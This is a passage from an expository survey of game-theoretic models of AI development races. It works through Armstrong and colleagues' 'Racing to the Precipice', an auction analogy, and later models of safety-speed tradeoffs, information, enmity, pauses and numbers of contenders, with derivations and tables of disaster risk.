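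The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team gains one point by dropping all its precautions, and the most capable team possible is μ points ahead of the least capable. At μ = 4, dropping all precautions closes only a quarter of that gap. At μ = 0.5, it would let the least capable team beat the most capable one, if the latter took full precautions. When μ is close to 0, skill hardly counts and the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions.

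### What each team knows

The outcome depends on what the teams know about each other. At one extreme, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Consider one team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε:

- The cut may turn a loss into a win. The chance of this is ε/μ, and the team then expects s instead of (1 − e)s, a gain of es.
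- The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n. In that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster.

The number of rivals does not affect ε/μ. Only the best rival matters, and wherever that rival's capability lies, the team's own is equally likely to be just below it. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so es/μ = 1/n and

s = μ/(en)

Now let each team know its own capability, x, but nobody else's. Suppose that every team keeps a fixed fraction of its capability as safety, so that s = kx. Its score is then (1 − k)x, the most capable team always wins, and a team with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Scores are closer together than capabilities, so cutting safety by ε works like adding ε/(1 − k) to capability. It raises the chance of winning by

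(n − 1)·xⁿ⁻²/μⁿ⁻¹ · ε/(1 − k)

Each extra win is worth e·kx, because the rival that the team overtakes has almost the same capability and therefore almost the same safety level. The cost is ε·(x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the added risk in races the team would have won anyway. Setting gain equal to cost gives e(n − 1)k = 1 − k, so

s = x/(en − e + 1)

If all capabilities are public, only the leader and the runner-up matter. Let Δ be the capability gap between them. When the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ, and it would then expect less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It therefore holds back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, which is why the leader chooses the safety level already used for the windfall clause:

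s = Δ/e

The runner-up could also bluff by cutting its own safety so far that it would regret winning. This would force the leader to cut its safety below Δ/e, and the result would still be a Nash equilibrium at any enmity below 1. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider this possibility.

In all three cases, an answer above 1 means full safety. The chance of disaster is the winning team's average value of 1 − s. On average, the highest of n capabilities is μn/(n + 1) and the gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1). These averages give the formulas in the third column below. The last column applies when some or all winners reach full safety. D stands for en − e + 1.

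| Teams know | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster for small μ | Risk of disaster for larger μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Their own | x/D | 1 − μn/((n + 1)D), if μ < D | Dⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

### How large is the danger?

The next table gives the risk of disaster for fields of two and five teams.

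| Enmity | μ | No information: 2 teams | No information: 5 teams | Own capability: 2 teams | Own capability: 5 teams | All capabilities: 2 teams | All capabilities: 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% | 67% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 20% | 8.3% | 33% | 23% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 60% | 56% | 72% | 42% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 4.0% | 12% | 27% |

Nobody has measured enmity or μ for real AI developers, so these percentages are not forecasts. The direction of each effect is more informative. In the model, less enmity and a larger role for skill always reduce the danger, and extra teams nearly always increase it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour building trust, sharing technology, merging teams and steering research towards methods in which taking risks brings little advantage.

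More surprisingly, "Racing to the Precipice" finds that the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. It calls this an information hazard, meaning that true knowledge does harm. Take two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1. If neither knows its capability, both keep full safety. Once each knows its own, it sets its safety at two-thirds of its capability, so even the most capable team possible accepts a 33 per cent risk. Weak teams now cut safety more than strong ones, which narrows the range of scores to a third of what it was. A small cut in safety is then three times as likely to change who wins, so strong teams have to cut as well.

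When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because even a very capable leader cuts safety heavily if the runner-up is just behind. Close races remain fairly common even when skill matters a great deal, so doubling the importance of skill (μ) from 4 to 8 at an enmity of 0.5 only about halves the risk. If teams know only their own capability, the same change divides the risk by 4 with two teams and by 32 with five, because a disaster then requires every team to be weak.

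Whether teams are safer knowing each other's capabilities depends on enmity and μ. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42 per cent if all capabilities are public and 56 per cent if each team knows only its own. At μ = 4, the teams are safer if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might share what they know when public knowledge is safer and keep it secret when it is not, but they point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

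### When five teams are safer than two

The last row of the table contains the one case in which a larger field is safer. When enmity is 0.5, μ is 4 and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues' explanation, that a large field is less likely to have a weak winner, is right when μ is large but doesn't fully account for the result at μ = 4. Extra rivals also make more teams willing to cut corners. With two teams, a team keeps full safety only if its capability is at least 1.5. With five, the threshold rises to 3. The chance that the winner falls below the threshold is 14 per cent with two teams and 24 per cent with five, so the winner of the larger field is more likely to have cut corners. But its cuts are smaller, because the best of five weak teams tends to be only just below the threshold. The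 average risk such a winner takes is one in three with two teams and one in six with five, which makes the overall risk 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

The benefit disappears as more teams join. With three or four teams, the risk is about 3.1 per cent. It rises to 6.4 per cent with six teams and 34 per cent with ten, because by then the line is above the highest possible capability and every team cuts corners. A larger μ delays this rise. At μ = 10, the risk falls from 0.75 per cent with two teams to 0.04 per cent with five. Even so, Armstrong and colleagues recommend splitting up teams only in very specific situations, because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other.

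### The race as a first-price auction

At an enmity of 1, the race that Armstrong and colleagues model is a first-price auction. They do not mention auctions, but the result follows from their formulas in a short derivation. In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and only the winner pays. A bidder who values the object at x and wins with a bid of b keeps a surplus of x − b.

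When enmity, e, is 1, the race is equivalent to a first-price auction. A team's capability, x, is its value, and its score, x − s, is its bid, where s is its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and keeps a surplus of x − (x − s) = s, while the losers get nothing. In the standard equilibrium with n bidders and values equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, each team bids (n − 1)/n of its value, so its safety level is x/n. This equals the safety level x/(en − e + 1) when e = 1.

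The auction also explains why the private and public cases agree in the first row of the table. If bidders know each other's values, the strongest wins by matching the second-highest value and keeps the difference, Δ. If values are private, the winner of a first-price auction pays the same amount on average, by a standard result called revenue equivalence. The average surplus is therefore also the same, μ/(n + 1). At μ = 1 this is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the risks are 67 and 83 per cent in both cases.

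Armstrong and colleagues write that private information is safer than public information when enmity is 1. By their own formulas, this is true only if μ is above 1. A leader can then be ahead by more than 1, but its safety cannot exceed 100 per cent, so wide gaps no longer make up for narrow ones. With two teams and μ = 2, the risk is 42 per cent if capabilities are public and 33 per cent if they are private.

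In a first-price auction, more competition makes bidders bid closer to what the item is worth to them, which raises the seller's revenue. The AI race has no seller, and nobody receives the safety that the teams give up.

The link extends to other levels of enmity. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) analyses bidders who dislike a rival's surplus, either out of envy or because a richer rival will be harder to compete with later. Each dollar the winner keeps reduces a loser's satisfaction by α dollars' worth. In the safety race, a loser gains 1 − e for each unit the winner keeps, so α = e − 1. Substituting this into the paper's formula for evenly spread values gives exactly x/(en − e + 1).

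Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. With two teams and μ = 1, their formula implies a risk of 73 per cent at an enmity of 1.5, up from 67 per cent at an enmity of 1. Teams with enmities above 1 are in the same position as the spiteful bidders of Morgan and colleagues, who prove that revenue equivalence fails when bidders are spiteful. It fails in the opposite direction when losers benefit from the winner's surplus, which is why public information is safer than private information at an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1.

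### Changing the assumptions

In the abstract of the version they published in 2016, Armstrong and colleagues add that their results point towards safer development if they persist in more realistic models. Several of the results change when a single assumption changes.

One assumption is that a point of safety always costs a point of speed. In practice, simple precautions may cost little and the last few may take years. Suppose that a safety level of s delays a team by s² points, so full safety costs as much as before but the first precautions are cheap. With no information, the equilibrium becomes

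s = √(μ/(2en))

For five teams with an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, the risk falls from 80 to 68 per cent, because skipping the quickest precautions saves too little time. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, it rises from 0 to 29 per cent, because the last precautions now take so much time. The zeros in the table therefore depend on a convenient assumption about how much time precautions take.

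Armstrong and colleagues also give every team the same enmity. Consider instead two teams with different enmities that don't know their own or each other's capability, with μ = 1. Team A has an enmity of 1 towards B, while B has an enmity of 0.5 towards A. In equilibrium, A's safety level is 68 per cent and B's is 78 per cent. A, the more hostile team, wins 60 per cent of the time. The overall risk is 28 per cent, compared with 0 if both teams had B's enmity and 50 per cent if both had A's.

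When capabilities are public, the leader's own enmity does not affect how many precautions it takes. The e in Δ/e is the runner-up's enmity, since the leader only has to deter the runner-up. If the leader could convince the runner-up that losing to it would be tolerable, it could take more precautions and still deter the runner-up, however much it disliked its rival.

The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster matters even more. Suppose instead that every team eventually finishes, and that an accident with any team's technology leaves them all with nothing. If enmity is 1 and μ is 1, five teams that know nobody's capability still choose a safety level of 20 per cent, because a team that loses the race gets nothing whether or not there is an accident. The chance that all five technologies are safe is then 0.03 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, all five teams choose full safety, compared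 with 40 per cent in the original model. A team's shortcuts can now cause a disaster even if it loses the race, and it has a reason to avoid one because it benefits from a rival's success. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into the part caused by a shared hazard and the part caused by the contest.

Bova and colleagues note that the original model applies even if the disaster does not destroy the world, as long as it hits all firms equally. An accident might hit them equally if it led governments to ban the technology altogether. If an accident ruined only the company responsible, its rivals might gain from it, and the payoffs would be quite different.

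### Does a tiny shortcut decide the race?

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 online essay based largely on joint work with Nuño Sempere, criticizes models in which an arbitrarily small difference decides who wins. It starts with two players who divide equal resources between safety and speed. Whoever puts more into speed is certain to win, so each wants to put in slightly more than the other. The extra risk always seems worth taking because it is tiny and turns certain defeat into certain victory.

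In reality, a slower team may get lucky, and a small shift of resources should change the odds only slightly. The essay derives a condition for this smoother race. In the notation used here, with r for the rival's safety level, a team should cut its own safety level, s, only if

(proportional fall in its safety level)/(proportional rise in its chance of winning) < 1 − (1 − e)·r/s

If two teams both have a safety level of 80 per cent, even odds and an enmity of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5. Cutting safety from 80 to 79 per cent then benefits a team only if its chance of winning rises from 50 to more than about 51.3 per cent. If the team's own safety level were 40 per cent and its rival's 90, the right-hand side would be negative. The team would then be better off slowing down and taking more care, even though it would lose more often.

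A reckless rival has the opposite effect. Suppose there is no enmity, and a team with a safety level of 90 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of winning faces a rival with a safety level of 18 per cent. If the team put as much into speed as its rival, its chance of winning would rise to 50 per cent and its safety would fall to 18 per cent, with both changing at a steady rate in between. It does best at a 25 per cent chance of winning and a safety level of 63 per cent. This raises the overall chance of avoiding disaster from 25 to 29 per cent, because the reckless rival wins less often. The essay originally gave a different rule for such cases, but after a commenter found an error, its author agreed that a team in this position should cut safety only while its chance of winning is below one in four.

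Rohin Shah, who had summarized the essay in his *Alignment Newsletter*, also commented. He thought it explained the odd result about information better than Armstrong and colleagues had. If a sudden jump in the odds rewards risk-taking, ignorance makes the race safer by blurring the jump. Shah doubted that many such jumps exist, because nobody is sure who will win and a company that comes second may still do well. He inferred that teams can probably learn a little more about each other without causing a problem. The discussion contains no reply from Armstrong, Bostrom or Shulman.

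Shah's explanation fits public information, where the leader is certain to win if it stays just ahead. It doesn't explain why it is dangerous for a team to know its own capability. The odds of winning change smoothly both when each team knows only its own capability and when teams know nothing, yet with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56 per cent in the first case and 0 in the second.

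Safety can also be low when the odds of winning change smoothly. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a small cut of ε reduces safety by a proportion of ε/s and raises the chance of winning by a proportion of εn/μ. All teams have the same safety level, so the right-hand side of the essay's condition is e. Teams therefore keep cutting until s = μ/(en), the formula of Armstrong and colleagues. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, the risk is 80 per cent without any jump in the odds. The essay shows that incentives to cut safety can be mild, but whether they are depends on how much a given shortcut improves a team's chances.

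### One decision or many?

In a further comment on the essay, a reader questioned whether a single race is the right model and suggested a game with hundreds of rounds, each bringing money and power in proportion to what a developer has invested in capabilities. A laboratory with nothing profitable to show cannot pay for a large research team, so it has a reason to neglect safety in every round, even if the final prize is far away. The essayist agreed that this case was important, but replied that the original analysis could still apply to those who shape such incentives, such as a government or the management of a company like Google.

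Armstrong and colleagues model each team as choosing its safety level once, but suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, by responding to each other's cuts. Suppose that two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ = 1 start with full safety, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. A's best first cut is to 82 per cent safety. B's best reply is 70 per cent, A's next is 62 and B's next is 57, and both gradually approach 50. Each team starts with an expected payoff of 0.5 and ends with 0.25.

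This process assumes that each team looks only at its rival's latest move. Teams that expected every cut to provoke another might never make the first one, or might stop partway. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every date and can pause. In some equilibria, the leader pauses.

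## How do gaps, hostility and information change the danger?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, the team with the best score always wins, and no team can wait until it understands the technology better. Later models drop these assumptions, which changes some of the original advice.

### A laggard that can still win

The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states deciding when to deploy a risky technology. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. At level 1, it can deploy only a basic version. At level 2, it can deploy either an advanced version or the basic one, which it now understands better and can use more safely. Each deployment ends in victory, a disaster for both states, or no result, in which case the race continues. The advanced version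 is more likely to win and takes effect before a rival's basic one. A state that reaches level 3 wins without any risk.

If a disaster costs each state 1, a rival's victory costs it e, the level of enmity. Two states at level 2 could both wait for level 3, and each would then expect to lose e/2. Suppose that one of them tries the basic version instead, and that this attempt settles the race with probability a and causes a disaster with probability δ. The attempt saves the state an expected a·e/2 and costs it δ, so both states wait only if

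e·a ≤ 2δ

If an attempt settles the race half the time and causes a disaster 5 per cent of the time, the contenders wait as long as enmity is 0.2 or less, which makes the race completely safe.

Above that level, the danger depends on the gap. Suppose one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1, enmity is 0.3, and each state has a 25 per cent chance of moving up in each period. A state's newest version has a 25 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but once the state has reached level 2, its basic version has only a 5 per cent chance. The laggard stays out because it would rather lose than take a 25 per cent risk. The leader also waits, since it will probably reach level 3 before the laggard catches up. The overall chance of disaster is 3.7 per cent. If the laggard does catch up, both states deploy the basic version and the chance rises to 8.7 per cent.

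A more hostile laggard reverses this. Suppose enmity is 0.9, knowledge grows very slowly, at 1 per cent a period, and each attempt with the basic version has a 14 per cent chance of settling the race. For a laggard, that 14 per cent consists of an 11 per cent chance of disaster and a 3 per cent chance of victory. For a state at level 2, the chance of disaster is only 1 per cent and the chance of victory is 13 per cent. If the laggard does nothing, the leader will almost certainly win, which the laggard considers nearly as bad as a disaster. It therefore makes the attempt, and the overall chance of disaster is 41 per cent. If it caught up, it could use the same version far more safely, and the overall chance would fall to 7 per cent. With an enmity of 0.6, the laggard would not make the attempt from behind, and the overall chance would be about 7 per cent whether it caught up or not.

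Stafford and colleagues conclude that a close race is safer than an unequal one if enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning with what it already knows. Otherwise the close race is at least as dangerous. They note that other countries might therefore reduce the risk by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Either policy could backfire if those countries misjudged the laggard's hostility or ability. They think reducing enmity may be better, since doing so never increases the danger in their model.

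### Why a safer technology can be more dangerous

Making a technology safer makes each attempt less likely to cause a disaster, but it also makes states more willing to make an attempt. Stafford and colleagues call this second effect risk compensation. The table uses the values behind two charts in their paper, with one state starting at level 2 and the other at level 1. An attempt settles the race 50 per cent of the time with the basic version and 95 per cent of the time with the advanced version.

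| Risk of disaster from a state's newest version | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 27% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

With an enmity of 0.3, reducing the newest version's risk from 25 to 16 per cent makes the race more than four times as dangerous. At 16 per cent, the laggard is willing to deploy the basic version. The leader would otherwise have deployed that version at a risk of 5 per cent, but now deploys the advanced version instead, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Even if engineers reduced the newest version's risk to 6 per cent, the race would be more dangerous than when that version was too risky to use.

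With an enmity of 0.6, the states already take every risk they can at 25 per cent, so the same improvement cuts the overall danger from 27 to 17 per cent. Safety research is therefore more likely to help between bitter rivals than between moderate ones. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes hold back small improvements until they can offer a large one, or work on making a less powerful version safer.

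The exact figures deserve little weight. The danger changes so suddenly because states have only a few versions to choose from, and with more versions it would probably change gradually. Stafford and colleagues also assume that states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available. At a risk of 25 per cent and an enmity of 0.3, there is another equilibrium in which both states would deploy the advanced version if they drew level, and the overall risk is about 10 per cent instead of 3.7 per cent.

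### When luck helps decide the winner

States in this model always know each other's position. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) return to a model in which each state chooses only its safety level, and compare what happens when capabilities are public, private or unknown to everyone. A state's score is still its capability minus its safety level, but the state with the higher score no longer wins for certain. The odds depend on the difference between the scores, as in the logit form, with decisiveness m. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the race of Armstrong and colleagues.

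Suppose that two states are equally capable and both know it. The calculation is the same as for the 2013 race, except that cutting safety by a small amount ε now raises the chance of winning by mε/4. The gain of e·s·mε/4 equals the added risk of ε/2 when

s = 2/(m·e), up to a maximum of 1

In the original race, two equally capable teams give up safety entirely, but they may keep all of it if luck also affects who wins. The table extends the calculation to unequal states with public capabilities and an enmity of 0.9. A capability gap of 1 equals the advantage a state would gain by dropping all its precautions.

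| Capability gap | Risk of disaster, m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 41% | 54% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 4% |

Close races are by far the most dangerous when decisiveness is moderate or high. At m = 2 they are the safest, because two evenly matched states take full precautions, while a state that is behind cuts some of its precautions. Stafford and colleagues describe a similar desperate laggard, but the effect here is much smaller.

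Decisiveness may rise as a project matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear. Exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress could therefore make a race more dangerous.

### Is ignorance always safest?

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams took the fewest risks when they knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm part of this. They prove that total ignorance is always at least as safe as a situation in which each state knows only its own capability. If capabilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, the safety level of two ignorant states is

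s = μ/(2e·D), up to a maximum of 1

where D is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as luck becomes more important. When luck plays no part, D is 1 and the formula is the one from 2013. With μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the risk of disaster is then 20 per cent. It falls to 11 per cent at m = 10 and 1 per cent at m = 5.

But governments can seldom choose total ignorance, because a state that runs a research programme will learn something about its own capability. The practical question is whether it should also know its rival's. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing less is not always safer here. In their main example, which uses the same values of μ and enmity, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones if m is above 6, and safer if it is below.

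As in the 2013 race, when capabilities are public, states that are far apart take more care, but those in a close race cut their precautions sharply. When luck matters more, cutting precautions does much less to help a state win, so states in a close race quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mainly from weak states, which respond less when luck matters more because they don't know whether the race is close.

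This suggests that openness is most useful early in a technology's development and most dangerous near the end, so a government could regret making it a permanent policy. The model takes the flow of information as given, so it cannot show when a state would choose to reveal or hide what it knows.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions matter. Overall safety becomes a weighted average: the winner's safety level counts for a share γ and the loser's for 1 − γ. Two states that know nobody's capability then multiply their former safety level (before applying the maximum of 1) by

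γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)

With μ = 1.44, m = 10 and an enmity of 0.9, the risk is 11 per cent if only the winner's precautions count. If both states' precautions count equally, it is 51 per cent. Each state still bears the full loss in its chance of winning from its own caution, but that caution now provides only half of the overall safety. Numerical results for public capabilities show the same pattern.

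The result depends on taking an average, which lets a careful state make up for a reckless one. If an accident with either state's technology ruins both, as in one variant of the 2013 race, a state benefits fully from its own precautions whoever wins. With the same numbers, each state then chooses a safety level of 97 per cent, and the risk is only 5 per cent. Spreading the responsibility for safety can therefore increase or reduce the danger, depending on how accidents combine.

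States may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies fear one more than autocracies do, based on research on how governments view military casualties. They find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when its rival is an autocracy than when its rival is another democracy.

### Can a state gain by pausing?

So far, a disaster has been the worst outcome, but its cost has stayed fixed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, vary this cost to ask whether two rival powers might each choose a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in almost every economically relevant field. Each state either pauses, which makes its technology completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins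 with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the capability gap and σ measures uncertainty. This is the logit rule again, with a decisiveness of 1/σ. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 points on it.

A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a disaster −C. W is the winner's advantage. It corresponds to enmity, and the two are identical if C is 0. If C is positive, a disaster is worse than a complete defeat, and the equivalent enmity is W/(1 + C). A winner-take-all race (W = 1) in which a disaster is three times as bad as victory is good (C = 3) therefore has an enmity of 0.25.

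In that case, with Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, frontrunner A wins 73 per cent of the time if both states make the same choice. The table gives the expected payoffs of A and laggard B, in that order, for a prize of 100.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 73, 27 | 10, 25 |
| A races | 37, −34 | 17, −22 |

If B pauses, A does better by pausing (73 against 37), and if A pauses, B does slightly better by pausing too (27 against 25). Mutual pausing is therefore an equilibrium. But if either state expects the other to race, it prefers to race, so mutual racing is also an equilibrium. Both states would be much better off if both paused, but each has to trust the other to do so.

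Roussel and colleagues derive the boundaries between such cases by finding the cost of disaster at which a state is indifferent between racing and pausing. Let B* = 0.15/σ. If the rival pauses, a state pauses too as long as

C ≥ (W/0.15)·(1 − exp(−B*))·q − 1

and if the rival races, it still pauses as long as

C ≥ (0.85·W/0.15)·(exp(B*) − 1)·q − 1

where q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The next table applies these conditions with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. It gives the values of C that lead to each outcome.

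| Capability gap | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A small gap can make a pause harder to agree on. If the harm from a disaster is set at 2, two evenly matched states could both pause, but with a gap of 0.1 they will both race. The laggard is now less likely to win if both pause, so it has more to gain by racing. With a gap of 0.2, the leader is confident enough to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard still races, but the risk of disaster is 5.7 per cent instead of 15 per cent because the laggard wins only 38 per cent of the time.

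Lowering the stakes also helps. With a gap of 0.1 and a disaster cost of 3, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 leaves mutual pausing as the only equilibrium. Greater uncertainty about who will win helps too. If σ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, two level states are sure to pause once the disaster cost exceeds 2.2, instead of 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence for a pause, because the outcome in the model depends on the damage from a disaster relative to the advantage of winning, and governments may have raised their estimates of both.

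The model's definition of a pause is a more serious problem. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without any risk, and collects the full prize. A real moratorium would delay the benefits, perhaps indefinitely, and might not make the technology completely safe. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one state always succeeds. The results are better read as showing when both states would accept full precautions than as showing when they would stop development.

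### What changes the danger in each model

The table compares the models' assumptions and the effect of each factor on the risk of disaster.

| | Stafford and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state chooses | When to deploy, and which version | A safety level, once | To race or pause, once |
| Who can cause a disaster | Any state that deploys | The winner, or both in an extension | The winner |
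| Wider gap | Lower risk if the laggard is weak or enmity is moderate; higher if it is capable and hostile | With public capabilities, usually lower; slightly higher when luck matters most | Higher or lower, depending on C |
| More enmity | Higher or unchanged | Higher or unchanged | Higher or unchanged (through W) |
| More decisiveness | Not varied | Usually higher | Usually higher |
| Public instead of private capabilities | Always public | Higher if the race is decisive, otherwise lower | Always public |
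| Safer newest version | Higher or lower | Not varied | Not varied |
| More than two states | Main results still hold | Not shown | Not shown |

Stafford and colleagues report that their results on gaps and safer technology also hold for more than two contenders, and give numerical examples with three states. At intermediate levels of enmity, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader. Three other results have been shown only for two contenders: the switch between public and private information at a particular level of decisiveness, the effect of the loser's precautions under averaging, and the conditions for a pause. Extending them may not be simple, because a leader has to deter only the runner-up when the best score always wins, but when luck matters, every laggard has some chance of winning and some reason to cut corners.

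## Do more contenders always mean more danger?

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, extra teams usually raise the danger because a team bears the added risk of its own shortcut only if it wins. Later models change this assumption, and in some of them extra teams lower the danger.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every contender eventually uses its technology and that the boldest one determines the risk for all. His example is the atomic bomb, which some Manhattan Project physicists worried might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone, whichever country detonated it.

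Each contender's boldness serves as its effort in a Tullock contest with decisiveness *m*. A disaster costs every contender 1, a safe defeat costs nothing and a safe victory is worth *v*. Suppose that all contenders are equally bold and that the probability of disaster, P, is proportional to the boldness of the boldest. If one contender becomes 1 per cent bolder, its chance of winning a safe contest rises by m(n − 1)/n² percentage points. P also rises by 1 per cent of itself, and a disaster would cost the contender 1 plus its expected winnings of v/n. The gain equals the cost when

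P/(1 − P) = m·v·(n − 1)/(n(n + v))

If v is no more than 1, the right-hand side falls with every contender after the second. This is because, as in an all-pay auction, an extra rival makes a small increase in effort less likely to turn a loss into a win.

The formula covers only small increases in boldness. In a large field, a contender with a one-in-ten chance of winning may gain from a large increase even if a small one wouldn't help. The table gives the risk in the least dangerous equilibrium for v = 0.1, an enmity of about 0.09. In the columns headed "any step", no contender can gain from a large increase either.

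| Contenders | m = 3, small steps | m = 3, any step | m = 30, small steps | m = 30, any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

As Polborn concludes, two contenders are still the worst case, but when the contest is very decisive, having more contenders helps much less than the formula suggests.

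His result also holds only if the newcomers are no keener to win than the existing contenders. A contender that is less bold than the boldest lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so they all match the boldest. The keenest contender therefore determines how safe the race can be. If m is 3, adding a contender with v = 0.5 to two with v = 0.1 raises the risk from 6.7 to 22 per cent.

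### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) came to a gloomier view of large fields in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which analyses firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect to lose, on average, from AGI's arrival.

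A small model with the same ingredients, though not the one in their paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose that the first firm to reach AGI gains 100 if nothing goes wrong, and that every firm loses 100 if there is a disaster. The probability of disaster equals φ, the share of its resources that the winner put into speed. If every firm put all its resources into speed, the industry's discovery rate would be 0.6 a year. The discount rate is 10 per cent a year.

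A firm's own victory is worth 100(1 − φ) − 100φ, or 100 − 200φ. Moving more resources into speed brings that victory closer but also makes it riskier, which costs the firm a further 200φ per unit of extra speed. As in Lee and Wilde's patent race, winning also means giving up a place in the race, here worth U. The firm stops adding speed when 100 − 400φ = U, so

φ = (100 − U)/400

| Firms sharing the pool | Share spent on speed (= risk of disaster) | Average years to AGI | Average value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Risk if the pool doubles |
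|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 10.0 | 67 | 13.7% |
| 2 | 22.7% | 7.3 | 16 | 21.9% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 6.7 | 0 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 26.9% | 6.2 | −12 | 27.5% |
| 10 | 28.3% | 5.9 | −21 | 29.3% |

With five firms, a firm's own victory is worth 46 to it and a rival's is worth −27. Each firm wins one time in five, so its average payoff is −12. If it left the race, a rival would always win, and its average payoff would be −27. Dziuda makes the same point in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. Since a disaster would also hit firms that had left the market, she says, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition makes firms invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expected losses.

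Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but reduce the risk of disaster when the number of firms is below a critical number and increase it when the number is above (last column of the table). In the small model the critical number is three. With two firms, AGI is worth having on average, so bringing it closer makes a place in the race more valuable, and each firm takes more care to protect it. With five firms, AGI is harmful on average, so bringing it closer makes a place in the race worth even less, and each firm hurries more.

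A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the small model, doubling the resources of five firms raises the risk from 26.9 to 27.5 per cent, but reducing the field to two firms and doubling the pool lowers it to 21.9 per cent. These differences are small, and they depend on made-up numbers and on the assumption that the pool stays the same size when firms disappear.

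### What a month of delay is worth

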